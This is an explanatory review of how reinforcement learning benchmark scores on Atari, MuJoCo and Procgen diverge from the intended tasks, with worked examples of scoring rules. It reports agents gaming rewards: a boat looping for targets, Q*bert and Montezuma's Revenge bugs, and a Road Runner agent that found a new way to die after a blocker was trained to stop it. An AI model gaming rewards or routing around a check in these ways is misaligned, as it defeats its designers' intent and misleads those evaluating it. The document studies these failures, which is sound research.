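# How often reinforcement learning benchmark scores diverge from the task they are meant to measure

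## What does a reinforcement learning benchmark score measure?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are shared collections of tasks such as video games and simulated robots, and publish a score for each method. Readers take the score as a measure of some ability, such as playing the game well or making the robot run. It is sometimes a poor measure, because a program can earn points by going in circles, exploiting a software bug or replaying a memorised series of button presses. A score-task divergence is a case in which the benchmark score misstates how well the program does the intended task. Such cases are easier to find than to count. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that they circulate among researchers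 mostly as cautionary tales and amusing anecdotes.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual setup for Atari games. At each step the agent receives an observation, normally the picture on the screen, and picks an action, a joystick direction with or without a button press. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a single number that for Atari is typically the change in score since the last step. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to a natural end such as the loss of the last life.

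Researchers report the plain sum of rewards over an episode, R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …, but most agents train on a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps later is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Machado and colleagues observe that agents generally perform better when they train on the discounted sum, even though researchers judge them on the plain sum.

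A score also depends on chance. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, affects things like the network's starting weights and the agent's early exploratory moves. Two runs of identical code with different seeds can produce quite different policies. Henderson and colleagues, whose experiments are summarised in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found that results also shifted with the codebase and with settings the experimenter picks by hand. A published score is therefore an average over several runs. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), for example, each raw Atari score is the mean total reward over the last 10 of 200 training rounds and over five seeds.

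### Three benchmark suites

The Arcade Learning Environment is a software interface to games for the Atari 2600 home console. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* to test what they called general competency, meaning that one method should do well across many games without being tailored to any of them. They chose commercial video games because an independent party had created them, so researchers could not slant the tasks. They tuned their own methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others. Later users have been less strict, and Machado and colleagues found some papers that chose settings using the entire suite and some that chose them separately for each game.

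MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven standard environments in Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks. The best known are locomotion tasks with simulated bodies such as Hopper, Ant and Humanoid. They test continuous control, in which the agent sets the force at each joint instead of choosing which button to press. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) gives the goal of all its locomotion tasks as moving forward as quickly as possible.

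The score in *Half Cheetah* mostly measures how fast a flat, two-legged figure with six driven joints moves forward. According to the Farama Foundation's page on the task, the reward at each step is the figure's forward speed in metres per second minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions. Each action lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the figure falls over. A cheetah that averages 5 metres per second scores between 4,400 and 5,000, whatever its gait. Scores do not always carry over between versions of a task. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that the Humanoid task behaves differently in two common implementations. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) is a separate set of tasks on the same physics engine, with a standardised structure and rewards that are easier to interpret.

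Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, out of concern that agents in any given Atari game might be "approximately memorizing specific trajectories" rather than learning a relevant skill. Procgen has 16 games, each with a nearly endless supply of program-generated levels. In the standard test of generalisation, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game and then plays levels drawn from the full range. Procgen also measures sample efficiency, which is how much experience an agent needs before it plays well.

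### The human-normalised score

A point in one Atari game is not worth a point in another, so researchers rescale before they average across games. The usual formula is

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random and "human" is a reference score from a person. Random play comes out at 0% and the human reference at 100%. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the table in *Agent57* (2020) gives 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent with 16.1 points gets (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8, or 50%. The Agent57 system itself averaged 790.4 points, which comes to about 2,740%.

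*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of human-normalised scores, in which 100% indicates human-level performance and anything higher suggests superhuman ability. The percentage depends heavily on which human set the reference score. The reference scores now in use come from professional games testers whom DeepMind employed for a 2015 study, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalises with them. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier used a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600. In the submarine game Seaquest, the beginner averaged 156 points and the professional 42,054.7. The best learning agent of 2012 scored 665, and that same score is roughly 1,160% of human level by the beginner's standard and 1.4% by the professional's. Playing conditions may account for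 some of that gap.

### Reward, score and intended task

The reward, the benchmark score and the intended task are easy to confuse. The reward is the number the agent is trained to maximize. The benchmark score is the published figure, usually the average total reward per episode, often rescaled. The intended task is what the benchmark's designers wanted the agent to be able to do, whether or not the reward reflects it.

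The reward an agent trains on can differ from its published score even when nobody has made a mistake. One reason is discounting, and another is that many Atari agents train only on the sign of each reward, so gains of 10 and 1,000 points both count as 1, while the published score uses the full values. These are engineering choices, and an agent that does well on the altered reward usually does well on the score. The gap between the score and the intended task is what misleads readers. Machado and colleagues warned that in some games an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would call the main goal.

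### CoastRunners

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known loop of this sort, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of performance on racing games.

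The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over three targets. It timed its circles to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, hit other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

Suppose that every target is worth the same, that a normal run passes N of them, and that each circle of the loop hits three. The loop then scores higher than a normal run if the boat can complete more than N/3 circles in the time allowed, however well the other policy races. The human-normalised formula would have concealed this problem. If random play earns zero or more, a score 20% above the human's normalises to at least 120%, which would customarily be read as superhuman racing.

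OpenAI gave only that one average, with no raw scores and no count of runs or human players, so the case shows that looping can outscore finishing the course, but not how often training ends in a loop. CoastRunners is a browser game, so the result is not evidence about the Atari suite, although accounts often treat it as an Atari result. Dharna and colleagues introduce it as an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written for teaching, calls it "an Atari boat racing game". OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announcement describes the platform OpenAI used to run the game. The platform offered Atari games and browser games as separate collections and, for browser games, read the reward from the on-screen score.

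### Five kinds of divergence

CoastRunners went wrong in one particular way. Changing a detail of the story at a time gives the others.

- The reward pays for the wrong thing. This is the real case: points for targets, when the designers wanted a finished race.
- The simulator has a bug. Imagine that the game had paid properly for finishing, but a programming error let the boat slip through a barrier next to the line. The reward would be sound and the software at fault. Behaviour that gains reward from such a bug, or from some other unrealistic feature of the software, is a simulator exploit. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, cite a simulated robot that was meant to learn walking and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.
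- The agent can pass the test without the skill. If every race began identically and the rival boats always moved in the same way, a memorised list of key presses could win it with no steering by sight. The original Arcade Learning Environment was deterministic in just this manner. Some games asked for even less: Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis the best policy was to do nothing, since a player who refuses to play loses no points.
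- The skill learned is a shortcut. Here the agent does watch the screen and does finish, but it follows a line of buoys that happened to lead to the finish on every training course, and it is lost on a course without them. Cobbe and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained Procgen agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels. When the same games served up levels in random order, it turned out that they had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".
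- The scoring rules distort the number. The policy stays the same and the figure moves, because of the choice of human reference, the time limit or the way of averaging. The two Seaquest percentages are an example.

A wrong reward and a simulator bug both lead to reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means getting reward in a way that satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose. Dharna and colleagues also separate these two causes, because the first requires a new reward and the second requires a fix to the environment. They add that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment specify the task together. CoastRunners is an example, because making targets stay down once hit would have prevented the exploit without changing the points. The other kinds of divergence overlap too. An agent that refuses to play Tennis passes a test without having the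 skill, and it also exploits a reward that doesn't penalize stalling.

An agent can learn a shortcut without any such loophole. The reward may be exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent may earn it legitimately on every training level. People go wrong when they infer from the score how the agent will perform on levels it has never seen.

### When a strange strategy is a good one

A surprising strategy is not evidence that a score has diverged from the task it is meant to measure. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a move beside and diagonally above an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, project leader David Silver recalled that Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line,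 and that some people thought the operator had made an error. AlphaGo won the game. Nobody calls the move an exploit, because the designers wanted a program that wins at Go and the move helped it win. The same holds for a trick in Breakout, where the goal is to clear bricks. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DeepMind's agent dug a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from the back.

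Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 at one end of a spectrum. At the other end is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down instead. They say there is no objective way to tell the two sorts of solution apart. That seems right for behaviour alone, but a benchmark comes with a claim about what it measures, and that claim usually determines which sort a solution is. OpenAI meant its benchmark to measure performance on racing games, so the lagoon loop is a divergence. If OpenAI had used CoastRunners only to test how well an algorithm can increase a given number, the same policy with the same score would have been a success. Krakovna and colleagues accept this for Atari, where they call it "unimportant" whether the agent used a loophole if the aim is to find out whether an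 algorithm can solve difficult tasks.

Atari is a difficult case because one group of people wrote the games and another made them into a benchmark. Bellemare and colleagues treat maximising the score as the agent's goal in every game, though they concede that humans often play without trying to maximise it. If an agent circles to collect small rewards, its score diverges from the task in a paper that claims human-level play, but not in one that compares two learning algorithms under the same rules. Reporting a human-normalised score of 100% comes close to claiming human-level play. The same agents can therefore yield different rates of divergence depending on which claim their scores are judged against, and a count means little unless that claim is stated.

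## Which Atari scores came from unintended play or from the test rules?

Many of the documented cases of agents earning points in unexpected ways come from Atari games. In some games, the agent scored more by exploiting a bug or repeating a loop than by playing normally, so its score overstated its skill. In others, the agent got stuck in a loop that earned few points, and its low score correctly reflected the failure. In still others, the score counter, the time limit or the choice of human reference distorted the score regardless of how the agent played.

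### Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player completes a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes and changing the colour of every cube while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents for this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that works by random variation and selection. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, had every copy play one episode, and combined the 50 best into the starting point for the next round.

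Two of the resulting Q*bert strategies were odd. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped progressing through the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned points, and the agent repeated this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first thought the points bought back the lost life, but later learned that the loop was a known bug in which the game does not count the jump as a lost life.

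The other strategy scored higher. The agent completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps. The same thing happens on an original Atari console, so the bug is in the game, not the emulator.

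The agent could not trigger this bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network 30 times, with up to 30 idle steps at the start to vary the conditions, and 22 of the runs scored low. The published average of 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, describes none of the runs well. If the eight successful runs averaged 970,000 points, they contributed about 259,000 points to the overall average, while the median score was low.

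Two more training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. On the usual human-normalised scale, where a professional tester's 13,455 points count as 100%, the first network and these two score about 1,980%, 124% and 37%. Only the bug explains why the first score is so much higher. The training method may also have favoured the bug, because each copy of the network played a single episode per round, so a copy that triggered the bug once could outrank one that consistently played well.

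### Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that deep reinforcement learning agents were already known to find in this game. The agent lets the coyote kill it at a precise moment on the first level, so that it has to repeat part of the level and can collect points there again. It earns more this way than it would on the second level, which takes an agent a long time to master.

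According to *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner with a score exploit that looks nothing like human play. The exploit scores higher than the agent's play without it, but lower than skilled play. "Superhuman" here means above a human reference score of only 7,845 points. The best human demonstration in the paper scored 20,200, about 258% of that reference, and the world record is above two million. *Trial without Error* calls the exploit a local optimum, meaning a strategy that small changes only make worse, even though much better strategies exist.

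The same paper describes an attempt to stop the agent from dying on level one. The researchers labelled 20,000 frames of play and used them to train a second network, the blocker, to recognise fatal actions and replace them. Deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames, then rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker. Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Presumably the blocker missed this because it looked too different from its training examples. The blocker had not removed the incentive to die, so the agent could still gain points wherever the blocker failed. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 with no blocker.

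### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer moves through the rooms of an underground pyramid and collects keys to open doors. Points are rare, so researchers use the game to test exploration, the search for rewards that random play hardly ever reaches. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method for such games. The program remembers situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. A later stage trains a neural network on the best sequences of play the search found.

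Each level ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing until the game moves the player on. A certain sequence of actions triggers a little-known bug, which players call the treasure room curse, that prevents the game from ever moving the player on. Of 100 runs of the search, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those 57 (89%) the highest-scoring sequence exploited the bug. Such counts are rare. The 89% applies to search results, not published scores, because the researchers filtered out the affected sequences before training any network. The trained networks averaged 43,763 points without them. A version of the search that was given the current level number spent less time on the bug, because it favored exploring from the highest level it had reached.

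In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) found another bug in the same game. Their method also searches first and trains a network afterwards. In the middle room of each level, a player who jumps left off a rope and hits the platform where a skull rolls loses a key and collects a reward for it. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick forever.

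Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector for this bug. Whenever the agent receives a positive reward, the program compares a patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room and checks the last four frames for sudden movement near the rope. If both checks are positive, the search abandons that line of play. They also discard any test run with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, to screen out the treasure room curse. A run could still collect 29 such rewards in a row, but those 29,000 points are small compared with their trained networks' average score of 196,312.

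Mhammedi and Cohan chose not to screen out the reappearing key itself. Some of their best agents pace between the first room and the one next to it until the key comes back, instead of travelling to keys in distant rooms. They call this a feature of the game, since certain levels cannot be finished without collecting that key several times. Salimans and Chen had already documented it in 2018, in work that trained an agent from a human demonstration. Waiting for a key is a fair way to win the game, so it doesn't undermine a claim about playing skill. It is more of a problem for a claim about exploration, because the agent gains points by visiting fewer rooms.

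*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a fault in the Arcade Learning Environment's version of the game, absent from the original, prevents a player on the last life from advancing to the next level. Losing a life does not reduce the score, and one version of Go-Explore had learned to die on purpose, either to get past a hazard or to return quickly to a room's entrance. It therefore often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare and could not advance. The researchers avoided this problem by ending its episodes at the first death.

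### Loops that earned little

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) carried out the broadest inspection of Atari agents' behavior. They trained two agents on 61 games, using more than four years of graphics processor time. The first, Rainbow, combines six improvements to DQN, the DeepMind agent that first reached reasonable scores across many Atari games. The second, Rainbow-IQN, is their own extension of Rainbow.

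In some games the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small reward and repeated it for the rest of training. The clearest example is Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until time ran out and never reached a good score. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

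These loops look like the one in CoastRunners, but the CoastRunners agent outscored human players. The Bank Heist agent's training had failed, and its low score accurately reflected how badly it played. Counting every strange loop as a divergence would therefore overstate how often scores diverge from the task.

Several other Atari failures are harmless in the same way. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while picking it up lets the player fly for longer. Agents do not learn the value of the fuel and die early. Most of the Seaquest agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved dived to the sea floor and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The best of them averaged 2,850 points, compared with the professional tester's 42,055.

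A low score is only a useful warning, though, if readers compare it with a demanding baseline. Suppose that a looping agent collects 1,500 points in Bank Heist. The professional tester scored 753.1 and random play scores 14, so the usual formula gives (1,500 − 14) / (753.1 − 14), or about 201%, which makes the agent look better than the tester. If the world record of 82,058 replaces the tester's score in the formula, the result is 1.8%.

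Episode length also affects scores, because an agent repeating a loop earns points in proportion to the time it runs. An agent that circles for 100 hours collects 200 times as many points as one that circles for 30 minutes. The same behaviour can therefore look poor under a short time limit and excellent under a long one.

### Reward clipping in Bowling

Bowling agents played badly because of reward clipping, the common practice of counting any reward above 1 as 1 and any below −1 as −1 during training. Clipping lets the same training settings work for every game, but it also removes the difference between large and small rewards.

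Toromanoff and colleagues explain that reward clipping discourages the best possible game of Bowling, an unbroken run of strikes. The environment gives a single reward of 300 for that game, which clipping reduces to 1. An agent that knocks down one pin with each of the 20 ordinary throws in ten frames gets a clipped total of 20.

| Way of playing | Game score | Total reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
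| Strikes throughout, paid as one reward of 300 | 300 | 1 |
| One pin with each of 20 throws | 20 | 20 |

With clipped rewards, the 20-point game thus earns twenty times the reward of the perfect one, so the agents learned to avoid strikes and spares. Rainbow-IQN averaged 29.9 points after 200 million frames of training, no better than after 50 million, while random play gets 23.5. The published score is not clipped, so it does reflect the failure, at about 5% on the usual human-normalized scale.

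Such behaviour also occurs without clipping, and removing clipping can cause new problems. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they noticed that their agents then concentrated on the largest rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. Their best Space Invaders agent hit the high-scoring mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies emerge to collect points for each new one, but it could not tell when the invincibility ended. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest compressing or rescaling rewards while preserving the differences between them, so that a strike in Bowling at least still earns more than a single pin.

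### Counters that roll over and games that freeze

Asterix scores can be misleading because the game's counter resets to zero at one million, and the emulator records the drop as a reward of minus one million. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points is therefore credited with only 50,000, far less than a weaker agent that dies at 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed this when the scores of their first Rainbow agent rose to a million and then jumped between zero and a million, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly. They saw the same pattern in the Asterix scores other researchers had published for Rainbow and for Ape-X, another leading agent.

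Toromanoff and colleagues also found the fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and *First return, then explore* reports it in Montezuma's Revenge. It is easy to detect because none of the 61 games has a genuine reward below −1,000. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore advise researchers to log large negative rewards and ignore them.

Human players seem to have reached a similar score limit. Seven of the world records compiled by Toromanoff and colleagues are exactly 999,999 or 1,000,000, including those for Asterix, Seaquest and Chopper Command. In these games, the world record may reflect the maximum of the score counter rather than the limit of human skill.

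In Battle Zone, and less often in Yars' Revenge, an emulator bug can also leave the game stuck, so the episode never ends. Taking random actions for more than 20 hours neither earned a reward nor ended the game. A single such episode can ruin an agent's training. The researchers found the bug by chance after removing the time limit, and they think other games probably have the same problem.

### Time limits

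Most published Atari scores come from episodes that stop after 30 minutes of game time, but Machado and colleagues stopped episodes after five minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, and the 30-minute limit gives about six times the score.

A time limit also hides differences between good agents. Rainbow, Ape-X and a third agent, IQN, have almost exactly the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this to the limit, because all three agents survive for the full 30 minutes and earn nearly all the points available in that time. The remaining differences in score come from minor variation, not the quality of the algorithms. As agents improve, more games become useless for comparing them.

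Unclear time limits have also led to errors. The highest published Atlantis score at the time, 2,311,815, came from proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method. Toromanoff and colleagues consider it almost certainly wrong because it seems impossible to score that much in 30 minutes. The paper that introduced C51, one of Rainbow's components, contained the same mistake, which was later corrected.

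Their remedy is to let episodes run for up to 100 hours and to stop one early only if five minutes pass without any reward. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, defends the 30-minute limit instead, arguing that agents in games like Kangaroo can go in circles forever. The objection has some force, because the five-minute rule stops a frozen game such as Battle Zone but not a loop that keeps giving small rewards. However, people set many of the world records over several hours, so an agent limited to 30 minutes can't match some of them, however well it plays. Neither rule works for every purpose, and a score is hard to interpret without its time limit.

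### SABER and the choice of human reference

Toromanoff and colleagues combined their recommendations into a protocol called SABER, a Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning. It has these rules, which apply in training as well as in testing:

- The environment repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time in place of the new one.
- The agent gets no signal when it loses a life, only when the game is over.
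- All 18 joystick actions are available in every game.
- Episodes last up to 100 hours, with the five-minute limit on play without reward.
- Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training episodes after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, not the score of the best agent they happened to see.

SABER also sets the 100% mark at the human world record instead of the professional tester's score. Toromanoff and colleagues took the records from an online register that covered 58 of the 61 games. The table gives both scores for some of the games discussed here, and the last column shows the world record on the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%.

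| Game | Random play | Professional tester | World record | World record on the usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 23.48 | 160.7 | 300 | 202% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753.1 | 82,058 | 11,100% |
| Q*bert | 188.75 | 13,455 | 2,400,000 | 18,090% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753.3 | 1,219,200 | 25,650% |
| Road Runner | 7 | 7,845 | 2,038,100 | 26,000% |
| Video Pinball | 15,720.98 | 17,667.9 | 89,218,328 | 4,581,700% |

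An agent that matches the tester is halfway to the world record in Bowling but less than 0.5% of the way there in Road Runner. On the scale where the tester's level is 100%, the median world record across the 58 games is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%.

The Video Pinball record alone contributes about 79,000 of the 99,300 percentage points in that mean. The tester beat random play by fewer than 2,000 points, and the formula divides every score in the game by that small margin. This also inflates agents' results. A Video Pinball score of one million comes out at roughly 50,600% of human level, although it is only 1.1% of the way to the record. The mean of human-normalised scores across games therefore depends largely on small margins like this one, which is why many researchers prefer the median.

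Rainbow looks much weaker when its scores are compared with human world records. Its original scores had a median of about 200% on the usual scale, which readers took to mean that it played twice as well as a person. Against world records, the same scores have a median of 4.2%. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended, the median was 2.61% with a 30-minute limit and 2.83% under full SABER rules. Rainbow-IQN did slightly better, at 3.13%. In half of the games, the best agent in the study therefore gained about 3% or less of the points that separate random play from the best human play.

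Changes in the test conditions lowered the score from 4.2% to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the gain of about 1.8 points that several years of research produced between DQN and Rainbow, when both agents trained under the same rules. The comparison is imperfect because it sets the original Rainbow against a new implementation. Most games also had a single training run, although repeated runs on 14 games gave a spread of only about 0.2 points in the median.

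World records are also a flawed basis for comparison. A record is the best result of the best players, perhaps after thousands of attempts, while an agent's score is an average over many episodes. Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate a few of the records from other figures, such as the distance driven in Enduro. An agent can also beat a record through stamina. Under SABER rules, Rainbow-IQN beat the world record in four games, and in three of them (Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids) it was still playing and scoring after 100 hours. No person could do that, but such endurance isn't quite what people mean when they call a player superhuman.

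The 200% and 3% figures compare Rainbow with different human baselines, so neither is its true level of play. Rainbow outscored one experienced tester in most games (200%) but fell far short of the best human scores (3%). "Superhuman" can mean better than that tester or better than the best players, and readers naturally took it to mean the latter.

### Top agents and remaining faults

Later agents have come much closer to the world records but have not passed most of them. Fan compared the leading systems on 57 games and found at least 35 world records that none of them had broken. An agent's mean score can still exceed 100% of the world records because a few enormous scores raise the average. Agent57, which beats the testers' reference in all 57 games, has a mean of 125.92%, and the later GDI-H3 has 154.27%. Agent57 also needed about 100 billion frames of training, equal to 52.7 years of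 continuous play.

Fan's count is several years old, and scores on at least the hardest games have changed since. Mhammedi and Cohan focused on three games where exploration is especially difficult. The percentages below compare their 2026 scores with the two human references that Toromanoff and colleagues list.

| Game | Average score, 2026 | Against professional tester | Against world record |
|---|---|---|---|
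| Montezuma's Revenge | 196,312 | 4,130% | 16% |
| Pitfall! | 101,972 | 1,519% | 89% |
| Venture | 6,436 | 542% | 17% |

For comparison, Agent57's successor MEME scored 9,429, 7,821 and 2,583 in these games. Unlike MEME, the new method has the advantage of being able to reset the emulator to any earlier state during training. Its trained networks play without that help.

A *Go-Explore* agent scored 18,003,200 in Montezuma's Revenge in its best single run, nearly 15 times the human record. Its search stage had used hand-supplied knowledge of the game, such as the level number, and the researchers had removed the time limit. The run lasted 28.7 hours of game time and covered 1,441 levels. Since every level after the third is nearly identical to the third, most of the score reflects how long the agent could keep repeating a task it had already solved. The agent still earned its score through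 intended play, by finishing levels.

Individual teams have dealt with most of the faults described here in their own code. Toromanoff and colleagues used their five-minute rule to get out of frozen games. *First return, then explore* patched the counter in Montezuma's Revenge, and without that patch its agents could not have learned to score above a million. Random repetition of actions has become a common test condition, and Mhammedi and Cohan used it at the 25% rate that SABER prescribes, but in 2026 they still had to write their own filters for the treasure room curse and the middle-room bug. Bugs like the one in Q*bert are part of the original game, so a benchmark that removed them would no longer test agents on the game that Atari owners played.

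## Can an agent score well while ignoring what it observes?

An agent can score well without using its observations if the same moves always lead to the same result, as they did in the original Arcade Learning Environment. The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of random numbers, and the environment started every episode of a game from the same state, so a memorised series of joystick moves always earned the same score.

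An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence or rhythm of actions that ignores what the agent observes, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to the latest observation. As *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an open-loop policy is much easier to find because it needs only one action per time step, whereas a closed-loop policy needs one for every situation the agent might meet. Engineers use open-loop control widely, but few people would say that an agent repeating a memorised sequence plays a game well, since the sequence can fail as soon as anything in the game changes.

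### The Brute

Machado and colleagues tested how far memory alone can go with a program called the Brute, which some of them had developed to exploit the determinism of Atari games. It learns as follows:

1. It plays an episode and records every action, observation and reward.
2. It adds the episode to a tree. Each node stands for one complete history, meaning everything that has happened since the start, and each branch is an action tried from there. Episodes that begin with the same moves share a trunk.
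3. It works back from the end of the episode to the start. The value of each action becomes the reward that followed it plus the best value found from the next node. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so a value never exceeds what the program has actually achieved.
4. It starts again and takes the highest-valued action at each node, with a small chance of a random action instead. That chance shrinks at nodes it has visited often.

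Suppose the best known sequence earns 500 points, and a random action halfway through the next episode leads to a total of 620. The Brute works back through the tree, raising the value of every earlier action on that path, and replays the 620-point sequence from then on. In a deterministic game, the same action after the same history always has the same result, so one trial of each action is enough and the observations stored in the tree are redundant. The Brute treats two nearly identical screens as unrelated, so nothing it learns in one position helps it in a similar one.

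Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 report by Bellemare and colleagues that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games. The Brute was less dominant when Machado and colleagues tested it on five games under a different protocol. They compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a method that computes a weighted sum of hand-designed image features. After 50 million frames of training, the Brute scored highest in Asterix and Space Invaders and lowest in the other three games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored 1.1, while the other two methods each scored about 32. A good sequence of actions will always work again in a deterministic game, but the Brute still has to find one.

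### Sticky actions

To stop memorisation from paying off, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, the random repetition of the previous action that SABER later adopted. At each frame,

executed action = the new action with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25 and retrained all three methods from scratch. The table gives average scores over 24 training runs, or five for DQN.

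| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

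Sticky actions cut the Brute's score in Asterix by 96% and DQN's by 11%. The Brute's scores with sticky actions are close to those of random play. *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* lists random scores of 148 in Space Invaders, 68.4 in Seaquest and 363.9 in Beam Rider, although the playing conditions were not identical. Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders, so sticky actions also make some games a little harder for agents that react to the screen. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for training Atari agents, found that sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and Rainbow but leave Rainbow ahead. The framework turns them on by default.

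The Brute did so badly because a long sequence of precisely timed actions is unlikely to work as planned. If a sequence contains 20 changes of action that must each take effect on exactly the right frame, and each does so with probability 0.75, the whole sequence works with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Twenty is a modest assumption, since a five-minute episode in this experiment had room for 3,600 decisions.

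A new action is delayed by exactly k frames when the environment repeats the old action k times in a row, with probability ςᵏ, and then switches, with probability 1 − ς. The probability of that delay is therefore ςᵏ(1 − ς). Machado and colleagues print (1 − ς)ᵏς, which appears to swap ς and 1 − ς. At ς = 0.25, their formula would give a new action only a 25% chance of taking effect at once and an average delay of three frames, which contradicts their definition.

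| Delay in frames | Probability when ς = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 or more | 1.6% |

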